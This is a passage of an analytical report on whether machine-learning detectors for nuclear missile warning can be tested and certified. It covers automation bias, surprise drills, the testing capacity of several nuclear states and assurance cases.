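Psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured a related effect in the laboratory for their 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage, and varied how often a tool was present.

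| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Volunteers searching for tools gave up sooner when the tools were rare. An exercise in which half the scenarios contain an attack could therefore make a crew look much better at detecting attacks than it would be on duty.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed about 30 per cent of cancers in test cases slipped into their normal work, where cancer is rare, and about 12 per cent when half the cases showed cancer.

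Some of this reluctance is reasonable. If $p$ is the chance of an attack before the crew sees any evidence $x$, an ideal observer who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors should report an attack only when

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{no attack})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed attack}}.$$

If a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, a crew should report an attack only when the evidence is more likely with an attack than without one, if the prior probability of attack, $p$, is 50 per cent. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely with an attack as without one. A crew may therefore be right to demand stronger evidence on a quiet night than it did in an exercise, but its exercise score was based on the lower threshold.

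The laboratory figures do not apply directly to nuclear warning, because modern crews respond to alerts and tracks instead of searching pictures for small objects, and they see missile launches often enough to stay in practice. But they never see a nuclear attack on their own country, so the effect is more likely to change how they interpret a launch than whether they notice it.

Letting people correct their answers may also help. Mathew Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect almost disappeared when volunteers could change their last answer, which suggests that many misses were slips from answering too fast. Wolfe's group later found that correction helped less when the targets were hard to recognise.

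### When the crew relies on the software

Adding a detector changes the crew's job from watching the sensors to supervising software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't detect it, or to act on a false alarm.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students in a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events they had to notice on their instruments. Others had an aid that was usually right, but when it missed an event, they responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

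These figures show why a human check may add less than it seems to. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of attacks and an unaided crew misses 3 per cent. If the errors were independent, the two together would miss

$$0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.15\%.$$

But if the crew overlooks 41 per cent of the attacks that the detector fails to report, as the students did with their events, the combined figure is

$$0.05 \times 0.41 = 2.05\%,$$

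or nearly 14 times as high. The crew still helps, since the detector alone would miss 5 per cent.

Professional training does not stop people from trusting automation that is wrong. In a simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that their other instruments did not support. Patriot crews in combat in 2003 had learned to trust software that misidentified friendly aircraft.

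Evidence on military decisions often comes from civilians. In 2024, Michael Horowitz, who had led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn published an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. These results give some reason to teach crews how a detector fails, but the task could not reproduce the fear of starting a nuclear war.

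That fear could make an officer doubt a correct warning, as Stanislav Petrov rightly doubted a false one. People also learn to ignore a machine that is often wrong. In a 2020 experiment by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, professional airport screeners dismissed many correct alarms about explosives that were hard to see, particularly when the machine raised many false ones. If a warning detector raised false alarms every week, its crew could come to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

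Long use of the detector may also weaken the skills a crew needs to catch its mistakes. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

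The question has become more pressing as commanders adopt these tools. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, during the war with Iran.

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what an AI system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and respond in time. Testers could run the same simulated shifts with and without a warning detector, and include cases where the detector misses an attack or reports one that the direct sensor feeds do not show. Comparing the crews' decisions would show how much they relied on the detector in the exercise.

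### Unannounced drills

One remedy is to test crews without telling them. The *War on the Rocks* article calls for surprise simulated strikes that leave little time to react and are combined with cyber attacks and misleading information. US nuclear forces already hold some no-notice exercises, but according to the article, many staff treat them as an obligation rather than as practice for something that might happen.

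Airport security offers a working example. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then reveals the fake as soon as the screener responds. This keeps screeners alert and lets supervisors measure how often each one misses a fake, and the false image never leaves the machine.

It is harder to make this work for nuclear warning. Suppose a crew has one convincing drill a month, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Only about one in 12,000 of the attacks on its screens would be real. A sensible officer would assume each was a drill, so a calm, correct response would not show how the crew would behave if it believed the warning.

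To make crews believe a warning, a drill must remove the signs that it is a drill, but those signs also stop other people from acting on it. In 1979, fighters took off because test data appeared on live screens. Hawaii had a similar failure on 13 January 2018, when a supervisor at the state's emergency agency began an unannounced drill during a change of shift. Federal Communications Commission investigators found that the recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." An officer who believed the message sent a missile alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

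Even a small chance of such a mistake adds up. To show that a crew mishandles fewer than 1 per cent of surprise drills, testers would need about 300 drills without an error. If each drill had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping into the live network, the chance of at least one escape would be

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%.$$

Testers can reduce the risk by running drills in a separate room with no outgoing connection, but an officer who walks into that room knows the attack will not be real. They could instead use the live control room and tell everyone outside it about the drill. That protects the rest of the chain only if the outgoing lines are blocked. Meanwhile, the crew cannot pass on a real warning, so a second crew has to keep watch elsewhere.

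## Do weaker nuclear powers have comparable testing capacity?

For testing, the United States has warning satellites, target missiles, a published manual for military AI, and a test office legally separate from the developers, although the Pentagon has halved that office's staff. Other nuclear states have fewer of these resources, or publish less about them, but this does not show that they could not validate a learned warning detector.

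The number of warheads is a poor guide to who is weak here. Russia has about as many as the United States, but it once lost all its warning satellites. A better comparison starts from what a tester would need:

- Warning sensors, since a detector needs something to read.
- Recorded launch data, ideally with the true answer attached.
- Target missiles and ranges, for staging launches on demand.
- Simulations that somebody has checked against real data.
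- A tester who does not answer to the developer.
- A red team free to report failure.

The first four depend on one another. A country without an infrared satellite has no infrared recordings of its own, and without recordings it can't check a simulated plume. The last two determine whether anyone hears about a fault and fixes it.

In the table, "documented" means that published evidence describes the resource directly, and "inferred" means that its existence probably follows from something documented. A resource marked "unknown" may still exist.

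| Resource | Russia | China | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors | Documented: satellites and radars, with gaps | Documented: satellites and radars | Documented: long-range tracking radars | Inferred: air-defence radars, perhaps nothing more | Inferred: air-defence radars, perhaps nothing more |
| Recorded launch data | Inferred: decades, from changing sensors | Inferred: own tests and some foreign launches | Inferred: own tests and the 2025 conflict | Inferred: own tests and Indian missiles | Inferred: own tests |
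| Target missiles and ranges | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented for ranges, unknown for targets | Documented for launch sites, unknown for targets |
| Simulations checked against data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent tester | Inferred: independent of industry, not of the ministry | Unknown | Inferred: partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Red team free to report failure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: unlikely |

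The lower rows are mostly unknown because anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a radar, but not of a test report.

### Russia

Russia has the largest warning network of the five. *Early warning*, a page on independent analyst Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists 15 operational radars at 11 sites and four satellites that may be working. The satellites were built to send data in real time to two processing centres, which pass the results to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow. Four satellites are probably enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites.

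Even the figure of four is uncertain. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system seems to be down to three* (2025) concluded that one satellite, Cosmos-2546, had stopped working in autumn 2024. By the end of 2025, Podvig had concluded that the others had failed too. He partly changed his mind in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). Colleagues had pointed out that all four satellites began shifting their orbits at the same time, around September 2025, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and one colleague had picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation. Podvig had been judging the satellites by the standards of an older generation, which had to hold their positions more strictly. If a specialist who has followed the network for more than 20 years can't tell whether the satellites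 are working, outsiders are very unlikely to be able to judge how well anyone has tested their software.

The radars have gaps as well. Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026) says it is not known whether they have resumed operation, although the website still lists them as operational. There were also reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk on 26 May 2024, but it is unclear whether it did any damage.

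Russia has been recording launches since Soviet times, but the older recordings may be of limited use for training a new model. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*, Russia was reported in February 2015 to have lost all its warning satellites and launched the first replacement that November, a gap of at least nine months. The change in satellite design probably matters more than the gap, because the old Oko satellites looked for missiles against the background of space, while the new ones apparently look down at the Earth and also receive light from clouds, snow and fires. Using a model trained on Oko recordings with the new satellites would therefore involve a large distribution shift.

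The new satellites' false-alarm record is also short. Even if they had run without a false alarm from November 2015 to October 2026, the $3/T$ rule would show only that the rate was below about one every three and a half years.

Moving a model from one type of radar to another could cause similar trouble. Russia's radars include the old Dnepr, Daryal and Volga designs and several versions of the newer Voronezh. D'Amour and colleagues trained eye-disease models on images from four types of camera, and the models behaved unpredictably on a fifth. Testers would therefore need results for each type of radar.

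Russia can get new recordings from its own launches. The site's recent posts mention a mobile Yars missile, a submarine-launched Bulava and an attempted test, probably of the Avangard glide vehicle. A 2010 post describes plans for Russia and China to notify each other of launches, which would give testers in both countries more reliably labeled recordings.

Russia has published few rules for testing military AI. In *The Principles of Weapon Samples Tests with the Use of Machine Learning*, Abrosimov (2024) reviewed 14 documents from Russia's AI standards committee and found that none contained a general approach to testing such systems. Most defined terms or described how to assemble training data. Abrosimov calls his article, which appeared in a Russian journal on weapons and economics, "polemical notes". It is a critic's view of the public standards and may not describe classified practice.

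Several of his proposals would suit a warning detector. He wants testers to use data that differ from the training set in meaning as well as quantity, and to try to make the model fail. He also wants AI experts on the commissions that run state trials. He accepts that nobody can test a weapon in every condition of combat.

Two of his other principles would be dangerous in nuclear warning, though he proposed them for battlefield systems. The first is that missing an important event is worse than raising a false alarm, so he would pass a robot that fired at an inflatable tank, provided such mistakes were few. The second is that testers should check what a system must not do, which he thinks comes to a few dozen situations at most. A list like that might work for a drone, which should not leave its route or fire on its own side. But the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 had four quite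 different causes, and it is hard to believe that anyone would have listed them all in advance.

Other Russian publications fill little of the gap. In *A Functional-Cognitive Approach to Testing Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Ground Robotic Systems*, Zayara, Nazarov and Zaytseva (2023) of the ERA military technopolis, a defence research centre, argued that acceptance tests for ground robots concentrate on the robots' performance. They proposed breaking the AI's abilities into parts instead. The Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026) announces a civilian standard, in force since May 2026, for assessing how AI systems affect people. The standard is based on an international one and includes no method for a military tester to measure missed attacks.

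Russia's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI says that its armed forces adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022. On paper, the concept calls for readiness criteria and for comprehensive tests at every stage of a system's life, including in realistic environments, but the submission gives no figures. In the same document, Russia calls for "ensuring reliability and fault tolerance" but objects to bringing "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into the international debate, arguing that these terms have no general relation to law. Russian engineers may well measure reliability, but Russia does not want other governments to make it a legal test.

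Russia's defence ministry promotes the AI it has to evaluate. *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes several hundred research institutes, design bureaus and testing centres coordinated by one ministry directorate. The ministry created an AI department in 2021 to speed up adoption. A ministry tester can be independent of the manufacturer and still be under pressure to approve a system the ministry wants.

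### China

China is moving towards a posture in which a detector's mistakes would matter much more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that China probably made progress in 2024 on "early warning counterstrike", which means launching its missiles after a warning and before the enemy's first warheads explode. China would rely on infrared satellites and large radars for the warning. The satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. China probably added two more satellites around the start of 2025, and its radars can probably check the satellites' alerts.

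China's launches have become more useful to testers. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile about 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such launch into the ocean since 1980. Nearly all the tests in between stayed inside China, so its testers have few recordings of Chinese missiles flying at full range. In December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon treats this as practice for a counterstrike, but if China's satellites recorded it, developers also have rare and valuable real data on several large plumes close together in time. However, the launch involved far fewer than 200 missiles, and all of them were Chinese. A detector in China would have to recognise American missiles, and it is unclear how many of those its sensors have recorded.

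China can also stage trials. Arms Control Wonk (2015) used satellite images to identify an interceptor test site near Korla, in Xinjiang, and a large radar close by. TWZ's *China Conducts Midcourse Missile Defense Test One Year After Last* describes an interceptor launched from Korla, apparently against a target missile from Shanxi province. It was the fifth such test China had announced in 12 years, about half the American rate. Even if all five succeeded, they would show only that the success rate is above 55 per cent. Another range, in the Taklamakan desert, has fixed and moving targets for long-range missiles, according to National Maritime Foundation's *China's Missile Target Range in the Taklamakan Desert* (2025). Launches at these targets give developers flights with a known end point.

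Foreign tests may supply more. Prag News' *China's New Radar in Yunnan Can Track India's Missile Launches in Real-Time*, from a regional Indian outlet, puts a new Chinese radar 2,000 to 2,200 km from an Indian test site. If that is right, geometry limits what the radar can record. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves, an object at distance $d$ comes over the horizon at a height of about

$$h = \frac{d^2}{2R_E},$$

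where $R_E$ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. At 2,000 km, $h$ is a little over 300 km. The radar could follow a long-range Indian missile through the middle of its flight but would see neither the launch nor a short-range missile that stayed below that height.

Much less is public about who tests the software. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that Chinese experts worry about weak military standards and testing practices, and about how the armed forces collect and manage data. It also finds that some of the other obstacles they describe resemble American ones. These complaints suggest that Chinese experts can criticise military testing in print. It is less clear whether an officer could tell a superior that a nuclear warning system had failed its test. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has removed two commanders of the missile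 force and one of its top engineers, which might make officers more honest about faults or more afraid to mention them.

### Is there a network to test in South Asia or North Korea?

India and Pakistan are so close together that warning gives their leaders very little time. Islamabad is about 690 km from Delhi. For a missile on the most efficient path, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the flight time is roughly

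$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 690{,}000}{9.8}} \approx 375 \text{ seconds},$$

where $R$ is the range in metres and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. That is a little over six minutes, and the time under power adds about a minute. By the horizon formula, a radar in Delhi could first detect the missile at a height of about 37 km, perhaps a minute after launch. Operators would then have five or six minutes to check the track, warn their leaders and get an answer.

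India has radars it could test, including Israeli Green Pine radars bought in the early 2000s and Swordfish, a long-range tracking radar it developed from that design. It has tested interceptors against target missiles since 2006. It is not publicly known to have infrared warning satellites, so a detector would probably depend on radar, with no second type of sensor to check the radar data.

Indian institutions also have some record of publishing unfavourable test results. In 2017 the national auditor reported that six of 20 Akash air-defence missiles had failed in tests. The Defence Research and Development Organisation designs most Indian missiles and runs many of the trials, but the armed forces also hold their own user trials. In 2024 the defence ministry issued a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of military AI. Independent testing of a nuclear warning detector therefore seems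 more plausible, though none of this proves it would happen.

Pakistan has air-defence radars, but it is unclear whether it has a network designed to warn of ballistic missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew for several minutes and crashed about 124 km inside Pakistan. Pakistan's military said that its air force had tracked the missile. Recordings of a real missile fired accidentally by a hostile neighbour are rare. This one would be a good negative case for testing whether a detector can tell an accident from an attack, but one case can't establish an error rate.

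India and Pakistan both obtained recordings of deliberate attacks during the fighting of May 2025. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an Indian BrahMos missile heading for an air base near Islamabad carried a nuclear warhead. Faster software can't determine this from a radar track, because the track doesn't show what kind of warhead a missile carries.

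India and Pakistan also agreed in 2005 to notify each other at least three days before testing a ballistic missile. Each could use the other's announced tests to check whether its radars miss launches, as long as the missile rises above the radars' horizon. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

North Korea has many missile launches to record, including dozens in 2022 alone, but it is unknown whether it has sensors that would give useful warning of an American attack. It put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit in 2023, but a satellite that takes photographs as it passes overhead can't watch continuously for launches. State media showed a large radar aircraft in 2025 but did not establish whether it worked. In April 2024, they also described a drill of a nuclear alarm system called Hwasan, or "volcano". The drill may have tested how orders reach missile units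 after an emergency is declared, but it is not evidence that North Korea can detect an attack.

That uncertainty matters because a North Korean law of 2022 allows nuclear use when leaders judge that an attack is imminent. They might base that judgement on intelligence reports, troop movements and radio traffic, with little or no data from missile-warning sensors. A model trained on such reports would be hard to test honestly in a country where contradicting the leadership is dangerous.

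### What Britain and France add

Pakistan has a small arsenal, weak institutions and a lack of allies, so comparing it with the United States can't show how much each of these affects testing capacity. Britain helps to separate them. By recent estimates it has about 225 warheads, compared with 180 for India and 170 for Pakistan. But its early-warning radar at Fylingdales is part of the American network, and the United States shares satellite warnings with it. Its defence ministry has also published a directive on dependable military AI. Britain therefore does well on several of the six resources, even though its arsenal is close in size to India's and Pakistan's.

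The Trident missile shows how useful an ally's test data can be. Britain's last two test launches, in 2016 and 2024, both failed. Two failures in two attempts are compatible with any success rate up to about 78 per cent, so on their own they reveal almost nothing about the missile's reliability. British officials point to more than 190 successful flights of the same missile, nearly all of them American. The combined record is persuasive if British missiles, submarines and crews are similar enough to the American ones, which engineers can check.

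Relying on an ally's data can also make testing harder. If American engineers retrained a model that fed warnings to Britain, British testers would need access to the new version and its training data to judge the change. Without that access, they could count false alarms but would struggle to find out why one had happened.

France has about 290 warheads by recent estimates, its own missile ranges and a strong state testing organisation, but much less warning data of its own. In 2009 it launched two small experimental satellites, SPIRALE, to record the infrared background a missile would appear against. They worked for about two years. Such recordings would help testers look for false alarms, but France did not follow the experiment with operational warning satellites. In 2025 it agreed with Germany to develop a European warning system.

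French engineers could probably have built a warning network sooner if the government had made it a priority. France keeps a submarine at sea that should survive a first strike, so it does not need to launch on warning. The French case suggests that good testing institutions can't make up for missing recordings, and that countries sometimes lack recordings because they chose not to prioritize collecting them.

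China may also have had help from an ally. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. If the help included software or threat models, the two countries' systems might make some of the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Evidence that anyone uses machine learning

The most detailed public evidence concerns research in China. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reviews Chinese military and technical writing on false alarms and sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one result. It cites papers from 2017 and 2018 in which researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army used AI-assisted models to identify ballistic missiles from several sensors' readings. Researchers from units linked to the Korla test complex also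 published a design for faster, more automated recognition. People at a missile test site might have real launch data, which would make their work more credible, but they would be poor judges of their own design.

Fusion can improve accuracy and keep a system working when one sensor fails. But it can also weaken the American practice of requiring two separate sensors to confirm an attack. Suppose a satellite reading is 100,000 times as likely in an attack as on a quiet day, while the radar, which detects 99 per cent of attacks, reports nothing. The radar's silence makes an attack about 100 times less likely. A simple fused model would multiply the two:

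$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} = 1{,}000.$$

If the model's threshold were 500, it would report an attack, while a rule requiring both sensors to agree would not. Multiplying the figures is sound if the satellite's figure of 100,000 is right, but that figure could be badly wrong if the satellite had picked up an unfamiliar reflection. Testers can look for this fault by feeding the model a false attack from one sensor and a quiet recording from the other. Any state with two sensors could run this test, because it doesn't require a recording of a nuclear attack.

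Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks the two-sensor safeguard, and suspect that it prefers technical fixes because political checks would slow a counterstrike. They may be right about China's priorities; one of their examples is a director at a missile-force research academy who was praised for removing security measures that slowed down command. But they admit that their evidence is indirect, and China could combine sensor data in one display and still have a separate rule for authorising a launch. Such a rule would be among China's most closely guarded secrets, so its absence from journals is weak evidence that it does not exist.

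They also found work that points the other way. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. An earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which Richter and Tom cite, found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. Abrosimov has the same priority in Russia, but he and the Chinese authors may not speak for the officers who run warning networks.

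Purchasing records show that the PLA wants such software. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for data-fusion algorithms and tools to improve sensors. These requests are stronger evidence of serious interest than a journal article, because an army usually invites bids only for things it plans to use. But fusion software has many uses, such as tracking ships, and a request does not show that anyone delivered a working product or connected it to nuclear warning.

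The evidence for Russia is weaker still. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reports a Kremlin statement that the arms programme for 2027–2036 will use AI widely. The programme's priorities include strategic nuclear forces, space systems and air defence, but the statement does not say that AI will be used in missile warning. The command centre of Moscow's missile defences and its radar are also getting new software, but there is no public indication of whether any of it learns from data.

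It is unknown whether India, Pakistan or North Korea uses machine learning to warn of a nuclear attack. Pakistan's air force set up a centre for AI in 2020, and North Korean scientists have published on machine learning for war games and reactor safety. Both countries therefore have people who could work on a detector, but this is not evidence that either country has one.

### Could they validate a detector?

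Strictly speaking, neither weaker nuclear powers nor the United States could test machine learning meant to detect a nuclear attack. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that little data from nuclear crises exists for anyone to train on.

Weaker states would be at a disadvantage in testing the parts that can be tested. A country whose sensors record 100 relevant launches a year needs three years to collect the 300 that could show that its detector misses no more than about 1 per cent. A country that records five a year needs 60 years, and by then it will have replaced the sensors and the software. Russia and China can probably test launch detection fairly well for the missiles their sensors have recorded. India can probably do so for radar tracks of short- and medium-range missiles. Pakistan and North Korea may have too little data for a useful estimate of the miss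 rate.

Correcting errors may matter more than collecting data. After the American false alerts of June 1980, senators published an investigation within months, and auditors revisited the subject for years. After the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the authorities officially reprimanded Petrov for breaking protocol, as Messmer recounts, and the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s. Soviet engineers may still have fixed the fault in secret, but reprimanding an officer who correctly doubted the machine gives other officers a reason not to voice their doubts.

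Secrecy makes all these comparisons shaky. Suppose there is an even chance that a state tests its warning software thoroughly, and that a state which did so would let some public trace slip one time in ten. If outsiders find no trace, the chance that it tests thoroughly falls only from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47\%.$$

If the state would normally publish something about its testing nine times in ten, the same silence would cut the chance that it tests to about 9 per cent. Silence about testing was therefore informative in the United States while the Pentagon's test office published its reports openly. It is much less informative in China or North Korea, and American silence has also become harder to interpret since the office took its reports off the open web in 2026.

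A weaker state can also reduce the testing it needs by choosing a simpler system. If an ordinary program alerts an officer whenever a radar tracks at least five objects heading for the country, testers can read every line of its code and check how it handles four tracks, five tracks, duplicates and missing data. They would then know what the program does with the tracks it gets, which no one knows for most neural networks. They would still not know whether an enemy would send five missiles or 200, or whether the radar would count them properly under jamming.

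Waiting for an explosion before retaliating removes even more of the problem. India's declared policy is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so it could base that decision on evidence that a warhead had gone off. Countries have recorded the flash, radiation and seismic waves of hundreds of nuclear tests, so sensors that detect explosions can be checked against real examples. But a country that waits must absorb the first strike, and its forces and chain of command must survive it.

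A state that bought a finished detector from an ally could end up worse off than with the simple program. If China trained a model on its own satellites and radars, Pakistan's sensors would give that model quite different readings, so China's test results would not show how well it worked in Pakistan. Pakistan would have to find that out by recording launches and false alarms on its own sensors, and it would start with very few of either.

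## What can be certified instead, and is it enough?

A government that buys or builds a warning detector will want it certified. Nobody can truthfully certify how many nuclear attacks it would catch, but officials could certify narrower things, such as how it behaved on old recordings, if they also stated what the recordings leave out. They could organise this as an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

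### The step that no test can check

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases and explains how to write one. A team states a top-level claim and breaks it into sub-claims specific enough for evidence to support. The team also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and answers each one.

A short case for a hypothetical detector starts with the top-level claim that the detector is acceptable as an extra source of advice for officers deciding whether a large raid is under way.

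| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It seldom reports a raid in peacetime | Replay of 30 years of recordings | The recordings include few crises |
| It notices single launches | Several hundred missile tests that its developers never saw | An enemy missile has an unfamiliar plume |
| It counts launches correctly when there are many | Conventional salvos and simulated raids | Jamming makes tracks merge |
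| Officers still check the direct sensor feeds | Exercises in which the detector is wrong | Officers stop checking after years without an error |
| A real raid would resemble the simulated ones in every way that matters to the detector | Intelligence about the enemy's forces and plans | The enemy plans something else |

No test can check the last sub-claim, and the conclusion depends on it. If $p_i$ is the assessors' confidence in sub-claim $i$, their confidence that all five are true must lie between two limits:

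$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\ \le\ P(\text{all true})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

Suppose they are 95 per cent sure of each of the first four and 60 per cent sure of the last. Their overall confidence is between 40 and 60 per cent. Even if further testing made them certain of the first four, their overall confidence would be only 60 per cent. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to calculate when some of the judgements are subjective, as the 60 per cent is here.

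The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so its advice is not strictly meant for a detector that only warns people. Directive 3000.09 apparently excludes such a detector too. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems has a broader scope. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and it recommends supplementing tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has certain properties. These methods could prove properties of a detector's code, but they could not show what an enemy plans to do.

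Critics of assurance cases object that the writers often know the conclusion before they start. The autonomy guidebook lends this objection some support, because it describes the main outcome as a high level of confidence among stakeholders, and writers with that aim will tend to collect evidence in favour of the system.

An assurance case can fail with fatal results. The Royal Air Force had one about safety, called a safety case, for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. It left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, and many of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. Officials could easily make the same assumption about a warning detector that had raised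 no alarm for 30 years.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 versions of a program, has argued that safety analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Listing defeaters is a step in that direction, but a small one if the same team writes both the defeaters and the answers to them. An outside reviewer could ask the team in advance which test result would make it withdraw the claim. Probably no peacetime result would make it withdraw the last sub-claim in the table.

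### Ways to limit the damage

Engineers can reduce the harm a faulty model would do, whatever the assurance case concludes. They could begin by running the model alongside the existing system. A one-way link copies live sensor data to the model, which cannot send anything back to the displays. A computer stores each answer before anyone knows what the event was. Analysts later work out what happened and compare the model's answer with the existing software's.

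Such a comparison can produce results long before anyone could establish an absolute error rate. Suppose the two systems disagree about 40 minor events in a year, and the model is right in 30 of those cases. If the two systems were equally likely to be right, the model would do that well only about one time in 1,000. A buyer would then have good evidence that the model is better on minor events, though it might still be worse on the rare ones that lead to serious alerts.

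Silent running reduces false alarms because developers can find and fix many of them before officers see them. It can also reveal missed test launches, but it does not measure missed attacks or show how officers would use the model's answers.

While the model is in use, a second program can check for unfamiliar input. When it flags a reading, it withdraws the model's answer and prompts the officer to rely on the direct feeds. This should reduce confident mistakes about new rockets and odd weather. It might also catch some attacks that the model would have dismissed, but not those that produce familiar-looking readings.

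The Pentagon's guidebooks describe a related method, runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted program takes over when a complex one leaves its safe limits. This suits a drone, which can usually land. A warning system has no equally safe fallback, because it could miss an attack by staying silent or raise a false alarm. A large raid would also differ from the data most models were trained on, so the monitor checking those limits might hand the work back to the crew when the crew was busiest.

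The crew therefore needs something to fall back on, such as a conventional detection program running beside the learned one. How much this helps depends on how officers combine the two programs' results. The table gives the worst case for each type of error, and these worst cases hold as limits even if the two programs tend to fail together.

| Officers receive an alarm when | False alarms, at most | Missed attacks, at most |
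|---|---|---|
| Either program reports an attack | The two rates added together | The lower of the two rates |
| Both programs report an attack | The lower of the two rates | The two rates added together |

Suppose the conventional program misses 5 per cent of attacks. If either program can raise an alarm, the pair misses no more than 5 per cent, even if the learned model recognises no attacks. This arrangement adds false alarms, which testers can at least partly measure. If both programs must agree, and the learned model recognises no attacks, the pair would miss every attack, and nobody would find out in peacetime.

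This is a serious problem for the adviser program that Sankaran proposed, which would present the case that an alert is false. To the extent that officers believe the adviser, it works like a rule requiring both programs to agree. It could prevent a war started by a false alarm, but it could also lead officers to dismiss a correct warning.

The two programs also need to be separate. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends code isolation, which keeps critical software apart from the rest so that changes to one do not affect the other. If the conventional program has its own computer, engineers can retrain the learned model without invalidating the conventional program's test record. The guidebook allows lighter testing for changes to noncritical software, but a model that reports attacks should never qualify for lighter testing.

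Developers should also keep the previous version of the model ready, so that officers can switch back within minutes if an update starts producing false alarms or missing test launches. Switching back does not remove faults that both versions share, and it comes too late if the update has already missed an attack. The older version may also never have been trained on the enemy's newest missiles.

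The last measure is to limit the model to advice, so that an officer can catch a false alarm before anyone acts on it. The model can still miss an attack, and automation bias may lead the officer to check less carefully than before.

### A truthful certificate

The buyer needs to know which parts of the system learned their behaviour from data. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that contracts require developers to disclose this, because testers and users may otherwise be unaware of "hidden AI". A certificate for a hypothetical detector could start with this disclosure. All figures in the example certificate are invented.

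| Heading | Statement |
|---|---|
| Description | Version 4 reads data from two types of infrared satellite. A learned model finds and counts missile plumes. Conventional code predicts where the missiles will land. |
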